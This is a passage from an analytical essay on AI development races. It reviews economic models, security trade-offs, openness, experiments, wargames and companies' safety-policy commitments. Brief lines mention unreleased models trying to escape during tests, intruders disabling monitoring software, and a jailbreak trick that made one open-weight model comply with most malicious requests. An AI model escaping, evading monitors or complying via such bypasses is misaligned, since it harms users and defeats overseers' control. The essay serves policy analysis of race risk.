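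Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that the accord would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's set-up, because the accord puts no limit on research and a laboratory therefore gains as much as before from going faster. The model leaves out the possibility that a board would slow down after reading an alarming audit.

Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If all three laboratories spent 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall to 53.6 percent, and under a common rule it would be 4.1 percent. The racing laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75 percent, all the compute they had left. Faster racing also offsets part of the gain from better safety methods, between 26 and 34 percent in Gan's examples.

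All these figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, then sets κ so that this is their best choice. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories race because of a prize, only that if they do race this fast at such high risk, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain it.

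If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent. The contest would then explain 44 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the laboratories want to spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize for speed.

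The results depend even more on whether researchers learn more about safety during a delay. If they did not, waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also leaves out income from customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. Counting those losses would strengthen the case for a common rule.

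### When everyone would rather slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites this exchange as a sign that the companies may face a coordination problem. An executive risks little by making such a remark, but the preference is quite plausible. A company that would slow down if its rivals did is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because in one it would race whatever its rivals did.

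In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government telling them to. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle safely, rises at a constant speed g, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

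A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Suppose for simplicity that the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, they advance faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this increase in growth, racing is better even for the two firms together, and they won't keep pace with safety for long.

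A firm in the lead that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps advancing. The growth it loses is (1 − g)α, and it avoids the danger only until the follower catches up. It will do this only if λ is larger than (1 − g)α. The possible outcomes are therefore:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other
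- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The risk rises as the firms move further above the threshold, but it affects the value of racing as much as a constant risk of 0.9 would. Two firms that start together at the threshold would each be about 16 percent better off if both kept pace with safety than if both raced. The race still continues, because a firm with a small lead would lose about 1.5 percent if it slowed down while its rival kept racing.

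Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting, but both could still race because each expects the other to. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, a pause means a long wait during which the danger continues, and the leader prefers to keep racing. An agreement that would have benefited both firms early on can therefore fail later, even though the danger has grown.

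Fudenberg and Koh then consider firms that develop models internally and release them after a delay. If a firm secretly races for six months while safety and its rival advance at half its speed, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. When the risk is low, firms won't pace themselves no matter how quickly they reveal new models. When the risk is high enough, they will pace themselves even with long delays. If the risk is between these two levels and can't rise to the higher one, they will pace themselves only if the delay is short. An outside evaluator working in each company could help by telling rivals about its progress before release.

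This need not contradict the 2013 finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the models deal with different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can also see whether its rival is keeping to an unspoken agreement and can respond if it isn't. Monitoring research speed could therefore help companies cooperate, while a report that a rival is only weeks behind could make them more reckless. In practice, the same inspection might reveal both how fast a rival is working and how close it is.

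Transparency can also backfire when firms don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't resume development after stopping, and each fears that the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, detecting more quickly that a firm has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is very fast.

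### Whether more competitors mean more danger

Most of these models have a small, fixed number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when an industry becomes more fragmented. Each firm in the model must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms devote more of the total to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

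Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would also affect firms outside the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Executives who warn of disaster while spending billions on AI may therefore be sincere. The same reasoning can lead a firm to support regulation that slows everyone, although a firm might also support it to keep out new competitors.

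Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, each may use some of the extra resources for safety, which lowers the danger. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. Limiting computing power could therefore improve safety in an industry with many firms but reduce it in one with few.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. They expect that if one firm can credibly commit itself to caution, its rivals will slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When N laboratories are nearly level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value that each survivor keeps, and by speeding up if it is less. With three laboratories, the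 threshold is three times the basic value. Gan sets the prize at exactly that level, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown. The disagreement comes from untested assumptions about the market.

In Gan's model, laboratories generally race harder when there are more of them, as the table above shows. Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger depends on how fast laboratories work and not on how many there are. If each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may respond to new rivals by doing less research. Total danger still rises with the number of laboratories in all the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

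*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion. Polborn assumes that all the competitors bring a product to market, and that looser restrictions make a product stronger but raise the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. He finds that having two competitors is the worst case, provided that no competitor values victory more than avoiding catastrophe.

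Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. If a 10 percent stronger product gives its maker about 1.3 times a rival's odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe under Polborn's formula is 6.7 percent with two competitors and 4.5 percent with five. If the same advantage gives 17 times the odds, the chance rises to 42 percent with two competitors and 32 percent with five. These figures are for the safest equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because one competitor's caution achieves nothing if the rest are reckless.

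In this case, adding competitors reduces the danger because each has less to gain by taking a slightly larger risk. A small advantage may well decide a race against one opponent, but probably not a race against nine. Yet a catastrophe is just as bad for each competitor however many others it destroys. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a crowded field is dangerous mainly because it diverts scarce resources from safety. Both kinds of pressure probably exist among AI companies, so adding a competitor could make the race more or less dangerous. Polborn is clear, though, that a single developer would be more careful than two.

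### Prizes that competitors can share

The models differ in who gains from the race, what safety costs, and who suffers if something goes wrong.

| Model | Who gains | What safety costs | Who suffers a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner, and others to the extent that enmity is low | A unit of speed for each unit of safety | Everyone |
| Gan | One prize-winner, plus a basic value for every survivor | Delay, while safety knowledge grows | Every laboratory |
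| Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*) | Both firms earn profits throughout | Growth given up while waiting | Both firms |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Chiefly the first to reach AGI | Resources that could have bought speed | Everyone |
| Polborn | Stronger products win more often or take more of the market | A weaker product | Everyone |

Companies can race even when there is no single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms stay in business but can still race towards disaster, because each increase in one firm's capability takes profits from the other. The danger grows as an advantage becomes more decisive. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. It falls to 49 percent if a head start counts for half as much, and rises to 81 percent if it counts for twice as much. Polborn's results follow the same pattern. The belief that the first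 company to reach AGI will take everything is therefore dangerous even if it is false.

The 2013 assumption that only the winner's safety matters is much more doubtful, because when several developers have powerful AI, the least careful one may cause the catastrophe whether or not it is ahead. In Polborn's model, all the competitors end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose they are. A cautious front-runner then does little to protect the world from a reckless company or state close behind, so there is reason to worry about rogue actors even if they have no chance of winning.

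### Who bears the disaster

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the 2013 model hurts every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that developers who ignore safety work faster and save the cost of precautions, but are the only ones who bear the risk of disaster.

The 2013 model can be changed so that a disaster ruins only the winner that causes it, while the loser always receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the developers. The follower then cuts safety to overtake the leader only if the leader's safety level, s, minus its lead, D, is greater than 1 − e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of 1 − e + D, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 40 to 20 percent. With an enmity of 1, it remains 70 percent because the follower considers losing as bad as a disaster.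 Making developers bear the harm from their own accidents should work better on commercial rivals than on bitter enemies.

Researchers disagree about whether greater danger makes competitors more careful when everyone would share the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not. If a firm faces the same chance of total loss whether it races or waits, waiting doesn't protect it, while racing gives it a chance of controlling the technology. As that risk rises, firms race at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions.

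In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater risk favours restraint because the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. Only the most advanced firm's capability determines the risk, and its rival may also slow down to protect its own profits. A company that believes disaster is coming whatever it does will instead reason as in the 2025 paper. Warnings about AI could therefore make companies more cautious if they think restraint would help, but hastier if they think it is useless.

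### When safety helps a product succeed

In all these models, safety puts a competitor at a disadvantage in some way. If that disadvantage shrinks, so does the pressure to take risks. Suppose that in the 2013 model each unit of safety reduces speed by k units instead of one. The follower then has to choose a safety level below s − D/k to win, and the leader can maintain a level of D/(ke). With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent, and when k is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

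Safety can also bring in business. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that one has ignored safety and refuse its products. If the careless developer works twice as fast as a careful rival, it gets two-thirds of the market, compared with half if it works at the rival's pace. But if customers have more than a 25 percent chance of finding out, its expected share falls below half. Counting what it saves on precautions would raise that 25 percent threshold somewhat.

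*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a more realistic market, in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. Two travel agencies, for example, might both use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Such errors damage an agency's reputation, and further training makes them rarer. The agency that invests more in this training has lower costs and can take business from its rival. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

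Frontier developers that sell their models to other businesses have a weaker incentive to invest in safety. They pay for their own safety work but recover only part of the benefit through their fees, so they may invest too little.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and studies errors that customers notice and that more training data can reduce. For such errors, competition does not always erode safety. But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they have little way of judging whether a developer has secured its model weights or whether its unreleased models try to escape during tests. An accident with an unreleased model can hurt the developer's reputation and sales, but only once outsiders find out.

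## Whether better security slows or speeds a race

Better security could speed up a race, because a discovery that nobody can steal is worth more to whoever makes it first. Customers can't judge a developer's security, so the pressure to improve it comes mainly from people who fear theft, and many of them expect better security to slow the race as well.

### A lead that thieves can't take

Better security slows a race if the front-runner has a real lead, would otherwise lose much of it to theft, and would use the lead to improve safety. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues gives an idea of how much safety depends on the lead. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (D/e), up to a maximum of 1.

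At an enmity of 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If a rival steals enough to cut the lead to 0.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5 percent. The risk rises even though the rival is still behind, because the leader could be overtaken if it kept its earlier precautions.

This assumes that the leader finds out about the theft. If it doesn't, it keeps its safety level at 0.75, and the thief can win the race by choosing a level just below 0.45. The chance of disaster is then about 55 percent, slightly lower than when the leader finds out.

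Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the United States and China. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, and he wanted them to be able to spend perhaps six extra months on safety research at the most dangerous stage. He accepted that strict security slows work, and that a company working 10 percent slower may lose ground to its domestic competitors. But he argued that the country is better off if all its laboratories work at 90 percent speed and keep their lead than if they work at full speed and everything leaks.

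Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for tighter export controls and action against distillation. The company thinks these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the three months that separate the best Chinese open-weight model from the closed models on sale. It warns that in a close race companies would release models sooner, with fewer precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, but its warning could still be right.

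A bigger problem is that D measures the lead over the next developer, foreign or domestic. If two American laboratories are a month apart, keeping China two years behind leaves D at one month. Security against foreign spies gives developers more time for safety only if something else restrains the domestic race.

Even a well-protected lead may be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants an early pause and an international deal.

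A lead can also be dangerous in itself. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn more about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that is far behind has too little chance of winning to take the risk. A capable state that is only somewhat behind can win by cutting corners, and will if it is hostile enough to the leader. If this state caught up, the shared risk would fall.

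This danger does not appear in the 2013 model because its follower never wins when everyone's capability is known. If Stafford and colleagues are right, security that keeps a bitter rival slightly behind could be worse than no security, while security that keeps it far behind could still help.

### A prize that nobody can copy

Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that securing the laboratories could make a race worse. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no lasting profit or military advantage, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. The incentive to race would be enormous if theft were impossible, because the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. In his view, each improvement in security moves the real world towards the second case, because fewer thieves can share the winner's gains.

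In Gan's model, the size of the prize could strongly affect both capability research and the chance of catastrophe. In the main scenario, the prize is worth three times the basic value that every surviving laboratory keeps. Laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If leaks reduced the prize to the basic value, laboratories would spend about 8 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. If perfect secrecy raised the prize to nine times the basic value, they would spend 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 percent.

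Both arguments fit the D/e rule. A developer that expects to copy the winner has less to lose by coming second, so easy theft may reduce enmity as well as the lead. If easy theft halves the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, the safety level stays at 0.75, which means a 25 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls only to 0.6, that chance rises to 50 percent. As long as the leader is taking some risk, better security helps if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity.

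Jordan himself points to evidence against his argument. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, even though states could probably steal models from any of the three biggest laboratories. On his reasoning, that vulnerability should have kept anyone from investing much in AGI.

Investors may expect to earn their money back even if a theft occurs, because a spy agency can't easily take over the victim's customers and needs many chips to serve customers of its own. If investors already spend this freely with weak security, somewhat better security probably won't speed up the commercial race by much. Theft threatens a military advantage much more directly than it threatens sales, so better security could matter more to a government deciding whether to pay for a national project.

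Leaks discourage investment only if developers expect them. A surprise theft shrinks the owner's lead after the money has been spent. If the victim then secures its next model, the two sides have similar capabilities and are competing for an advantage that the winner can keep. Tightening security only after a major theft could therefore combine the dangers that Aschenbrenner and Jordan describe, which is a good reason to do it earlier.

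### If every laboratory published its findings

Gan also considers complete openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. All three then share one frontier, which advances with the average amount of research they do. A laboratory that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself, so it can't improve its chance of winning the prize.

Sharing also removes the hazard externality, in which a laboratory gets the full benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger. The shared frontier moves with the average, so a laboratory's research brings its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before. The laboratories therefore slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

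Real releases fall well short of this. A laboratory that waits three months before publishing can keep a lead of up to three months, which in Gan's model raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent. It may also keep some research private, which gives it a reason to speed up again. Companies that release open weights often keep their training methods to themselves, so rivals can run the model without learning everything that went into it.

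Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. Laboratories could share findings only with other domestic laboratories, but keeping them from foreigners would again require security. Gan also assumes that computing power will keep growing no matter how little laboratories can earn from it. If Jordan is right about investors, openness would slow the race further by cutting off funding.

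The greatest danger of openness comes from rogue actors. A terrorist group has no commercial prize to win and no reason to slow down because others have. Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some of those safeguards are weak to begin with. The American government's testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Gan's 6 percent chance of catastrophe under a common rule covers loss of control at the three laboratories but not misuse by outsiders, so it can't show that full openness would be safe.

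### When rivals have to guess

A developer that can't see its rivals' progress may assume the worst. If the leader in the earlier example is 0.6 ahead but assumes a lead of only 0.3 to be cautious, it chooses a safety level of 0.375. The chance of disaster is then 62.5 percent, the same as if a theft had halved its lead.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines when such secrecy is worse than openness. It keeps most of the 2013 model but lets luck affect who wins. One state's odds of beating another are e^(mΔ), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. Δ is the difference between their scores (capability minus safety), and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 55 percent chance of winning when m = 2 and 99 percent when m = 50.

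As in the 2013 model, competitors who know each other's capabilities take fewer risks when the race is uneven and more when it is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. The 2013 model is the extreme case of a decisive race, because the highest score always wins, so its finding that sharing information can be dangerous may not apply when luck matters more.

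Secrecy also makes restraint harder to arrange. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can go on racing until disaster strikes because each would learn too late that the other had stopped. This can happen even if both firms are rational, each knows the other is rational, and both would rather stop together. It can't happen if each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

Sometimes a developer reveals its progress by trying to protect others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. The announcement also revealed to competitors what the model could do. OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for security work shortly afterwards, though Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cautions that public records can't establish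 whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence from mathematics that news of progress can prompt rivals to act. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger decides whether to warn the public, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. The proof makes rushing look riskier but also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. Suppose that 60 percent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and that a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is more than 50 percent likely to be advanced. Suppose also that being chased costs an advanced laboratory twice as much as it costs others, and that this larger cost equals the benefit of warning. The rival then speeds up after half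 of all warnings, and advanced laboratories are only two-thirds as likely as others to warn the public.

A confidential channel to a smaller group of defenders can make rivals much less likely to speed up after each public warning. Public warnings can still be worthwhile. Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce overall risk, even though some prompt rivals to speed up, if a laboratory's only reward for giving a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm the laboratory.

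### The cost to safety research

Strict security also hinders AI safety research. Many safety experiments need a laboratory's strongest model. Researchers try to provoke it into misbehaving, check whether monitoring software notices, or study its internal workings. Weight enclaves and compartments would slow these experiments. Researchers might also need approval to export large sets of results, since these could reveal information about the weights, and outside researchers would find it even harder to get access.

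Suppose, as an illustration, that strict security slows a laboratory's safety work by 30 percent. Work that would have taken 12 months now takes about 17, so security has to preserve at least five extra months of lead to make up for the delay. That seems quite possible if a state would otherwise steal everything, but less likely if the nearest competitor is a company doing its own research. Security also slows capability research, which gives safety work more time if rivals face the same restrictions but reduces the laboratory's lead if they don't.

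Some security measures directly support safety work. An intruder who could alter a model's training data might make the model more dangerous or disable the software that monitors it, without copying its weights.

It is hard for rivals to share safety findings while keeping everything else secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research can also advance capabilities and that joint projects can expose sensitive information. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI hacking could do to it.

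### What to protect, and from whom

A developer can protect its weights, its methods or the fact that it has made progress, and each kind of protection affects different people in different ways. Much of the disagreement about whether security slows or speeds a race comes from treating all three as the same thing.

| What the developer protects | From terrorists and criminals | From close rivals | From inspectors |
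|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reduces misuse, with little effect on the race | Preserves the lead but makes winning more valuable | Unnecessary if inspectors can test the model without a copy |
| Methods | Matters less while training needs many chips | Preserves the lead for longest but may raise the prize most | May prevent checks on research, though not on finished models |
| The fact of progress | Does little to prevent misuse | Encourages worst-case guesses and makes pacing harder | Makes a promise to slow down impossible to check |

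If developers guarded the weights from everyone but showed inspectors how capable the unreleased models are, they would reduce misuse without adding to suspicion. They could confidentially tell the affected defenders about specific vulnerabilities.

Inspectors can do their work without taking anything out of the building. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for AI legislation, which include embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Privacy-preserving tests could limit what inspectors from a rival country learn. But inspections reassure only the people who receive the findings, so a purely American arrangement would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

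The effect of keeping methods from close rivals is the hardest to judge, because secrecy may both preserve a useful lead and raise the reward for winning. One alternative to complete secrecy is the bargain modeled in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

Some of the remaining questions can be tested with evidence. If Jordan is right, investment should fall after credible reports of theft, other things being equal, and rise when a company becomes much harder to steal from. Analysts could look for such a fall after the September advisory on distillation and the December reports of weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Aschenbrenner is right, a company should spend longer on testing when its lead grows. If companies disclosed when training ended, researchers could compare how long each company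 took to release a finished model with the gap between that company and its nearest competitor.

The effect of suspicion is harder to measure, but governments could compare their old estimates of rival projects with what later became public. The secure pilot sites that Nevo proposes could help measure how much security slows safety research. A team could run the same experiments inside and outside one of these sites and record how much longer they take inside.

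## How people and companies behave when they fall behind

In the race models, a competitor cuts safety whenever that raises its expected payoff. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, and companies also have to consider their reputations, regulators and worried employees. There is now some evidence on how people and companies behave, but little of it comes from companies that are clearly behind.

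### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online participants to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 to Safe's 1 against a Safe rival and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

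The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Players could expect about nine rounds but couldn't know which would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows one player's expected earnings over nine rounds, calculated from these rules.

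| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against an always Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against an always Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the two riskier groups, a pair of careful players did much better than a pair of reckless ones. But a single Unsafe move could beat a rival who always played Safe. Over nine rounds, that one move carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the riskiest group, and it raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Players therefore had a reason to play Unsafe occasionally at every level of risk.

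Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group later.

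The positive findings come from analyses that the researchers planned only after seeing these results. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

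The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an Unsafe move. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that a larger lead went with slightly higher odds of another Unsafe move.

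The rules could explain whatever effect there is. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was far behind could collect the higher pay for Unsafe moves at almost no risk. Such a player may have chosen those moves for the pay, not out of fear of falling behind.

The experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival, because every pair was competing. It also can't show that one move caused the next, because each choice depended on everything that came before. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The participants, 44 percent of them from South Africa, were individuals playing a short game, not boards of directors advised by engineers and lawyers. They could catch up only by being unsafe, while a real company can hire a rival's staff, buy more chips or copy its model's answers.

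The tendency to copy a rival's last move is the finding most likely to apply to companies. Other researchers have seen it in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and it can spread caution as well as recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The most successful strategy copied the rival after the first move, which was Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 percent and Safe when it was 90 percent. But the model matched the real players best when success had little influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that the players' choices were quite noisy.

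### Role-playing games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) studied Intelligence Rising, a game that also allows spying, diplomacy and war. Four teams play governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese, that are trying to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among projects and takes up to two policy actions, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides the results. At the end, a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

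The study draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies in the games almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally. The racing is hard to reconcile with Gan's result that full openness would slow a race. However, Gan's laboratories share one frontier, while players in the games still competed to apply the findings first.

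Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Deception was common too. For example, one company signed a treaty against risky research and then did the research in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so one team rarely ended the race in sole control.

Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc sometimes attacked to stop the winner from using its AI. Attacks by China were more likely when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and when the players reached a hasty agreement, someone often broke it. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation, which worked best when it began early and included strict verification.

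The game's design produces some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. "Cyber power" is also one of only four resources that the teams track, so players will probably hack. In the final turn, players have less reason for restraint because they won't have to live with the consequences.

The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the study from their own recollections. They filled out a record for only 17 of the 43 games and give few counts of how often each outcome occurred. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and in at least 10 games more than half worked in AI development or governance. The host groups listed in the study include AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students, but no government body. The study does not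 cover a newer version of the game, introduced in 2023, which has a menu of possible AI policies.

The games can therefore help planners find moves they might overlook, such as an attack by the losing side, but they can't show how likely those moves are.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written into their safety policies what they will do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model with weaker protections. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

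Anthropic went further and dropped a safety commitment in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Earlier versions of the policy had allowed the company to change its commitments if rivals made no similar ones, but many people had understood the promise to pause as binding.

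Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Yet Anthropic also acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and a capability race can begin in this way even if no one has cheated.

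An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations once it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The last row of the table describes a case the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as long as necessary, unless it stops believing that the lead is significant |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match them or do better, and delay until it can |
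| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close or ahead and lacks strong safeguards | None, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

This is much like the 2013 race model, in which the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. One careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second commitment, and a stolen model that wiped out its lead would release it from the first. The commitments are therefore weakest when competitors are careless or have caught up, which is what people who fear a race worry about most.

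Anthropic gave reasons other than competition for some of the weakenings. The policy's changelog records that in October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats covered by the security standard for its stronger models. Both times it argued that the models didn't justify the protection. These changes may have been reasonable, but they also saved effort, and by February 2026 the company was accusing Chinese rivals of distilling Claude on a huge scale. The 2026 policy did add some duties, including regular public risk reports and outside review of some of them.

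### Delays and pauses in 2026

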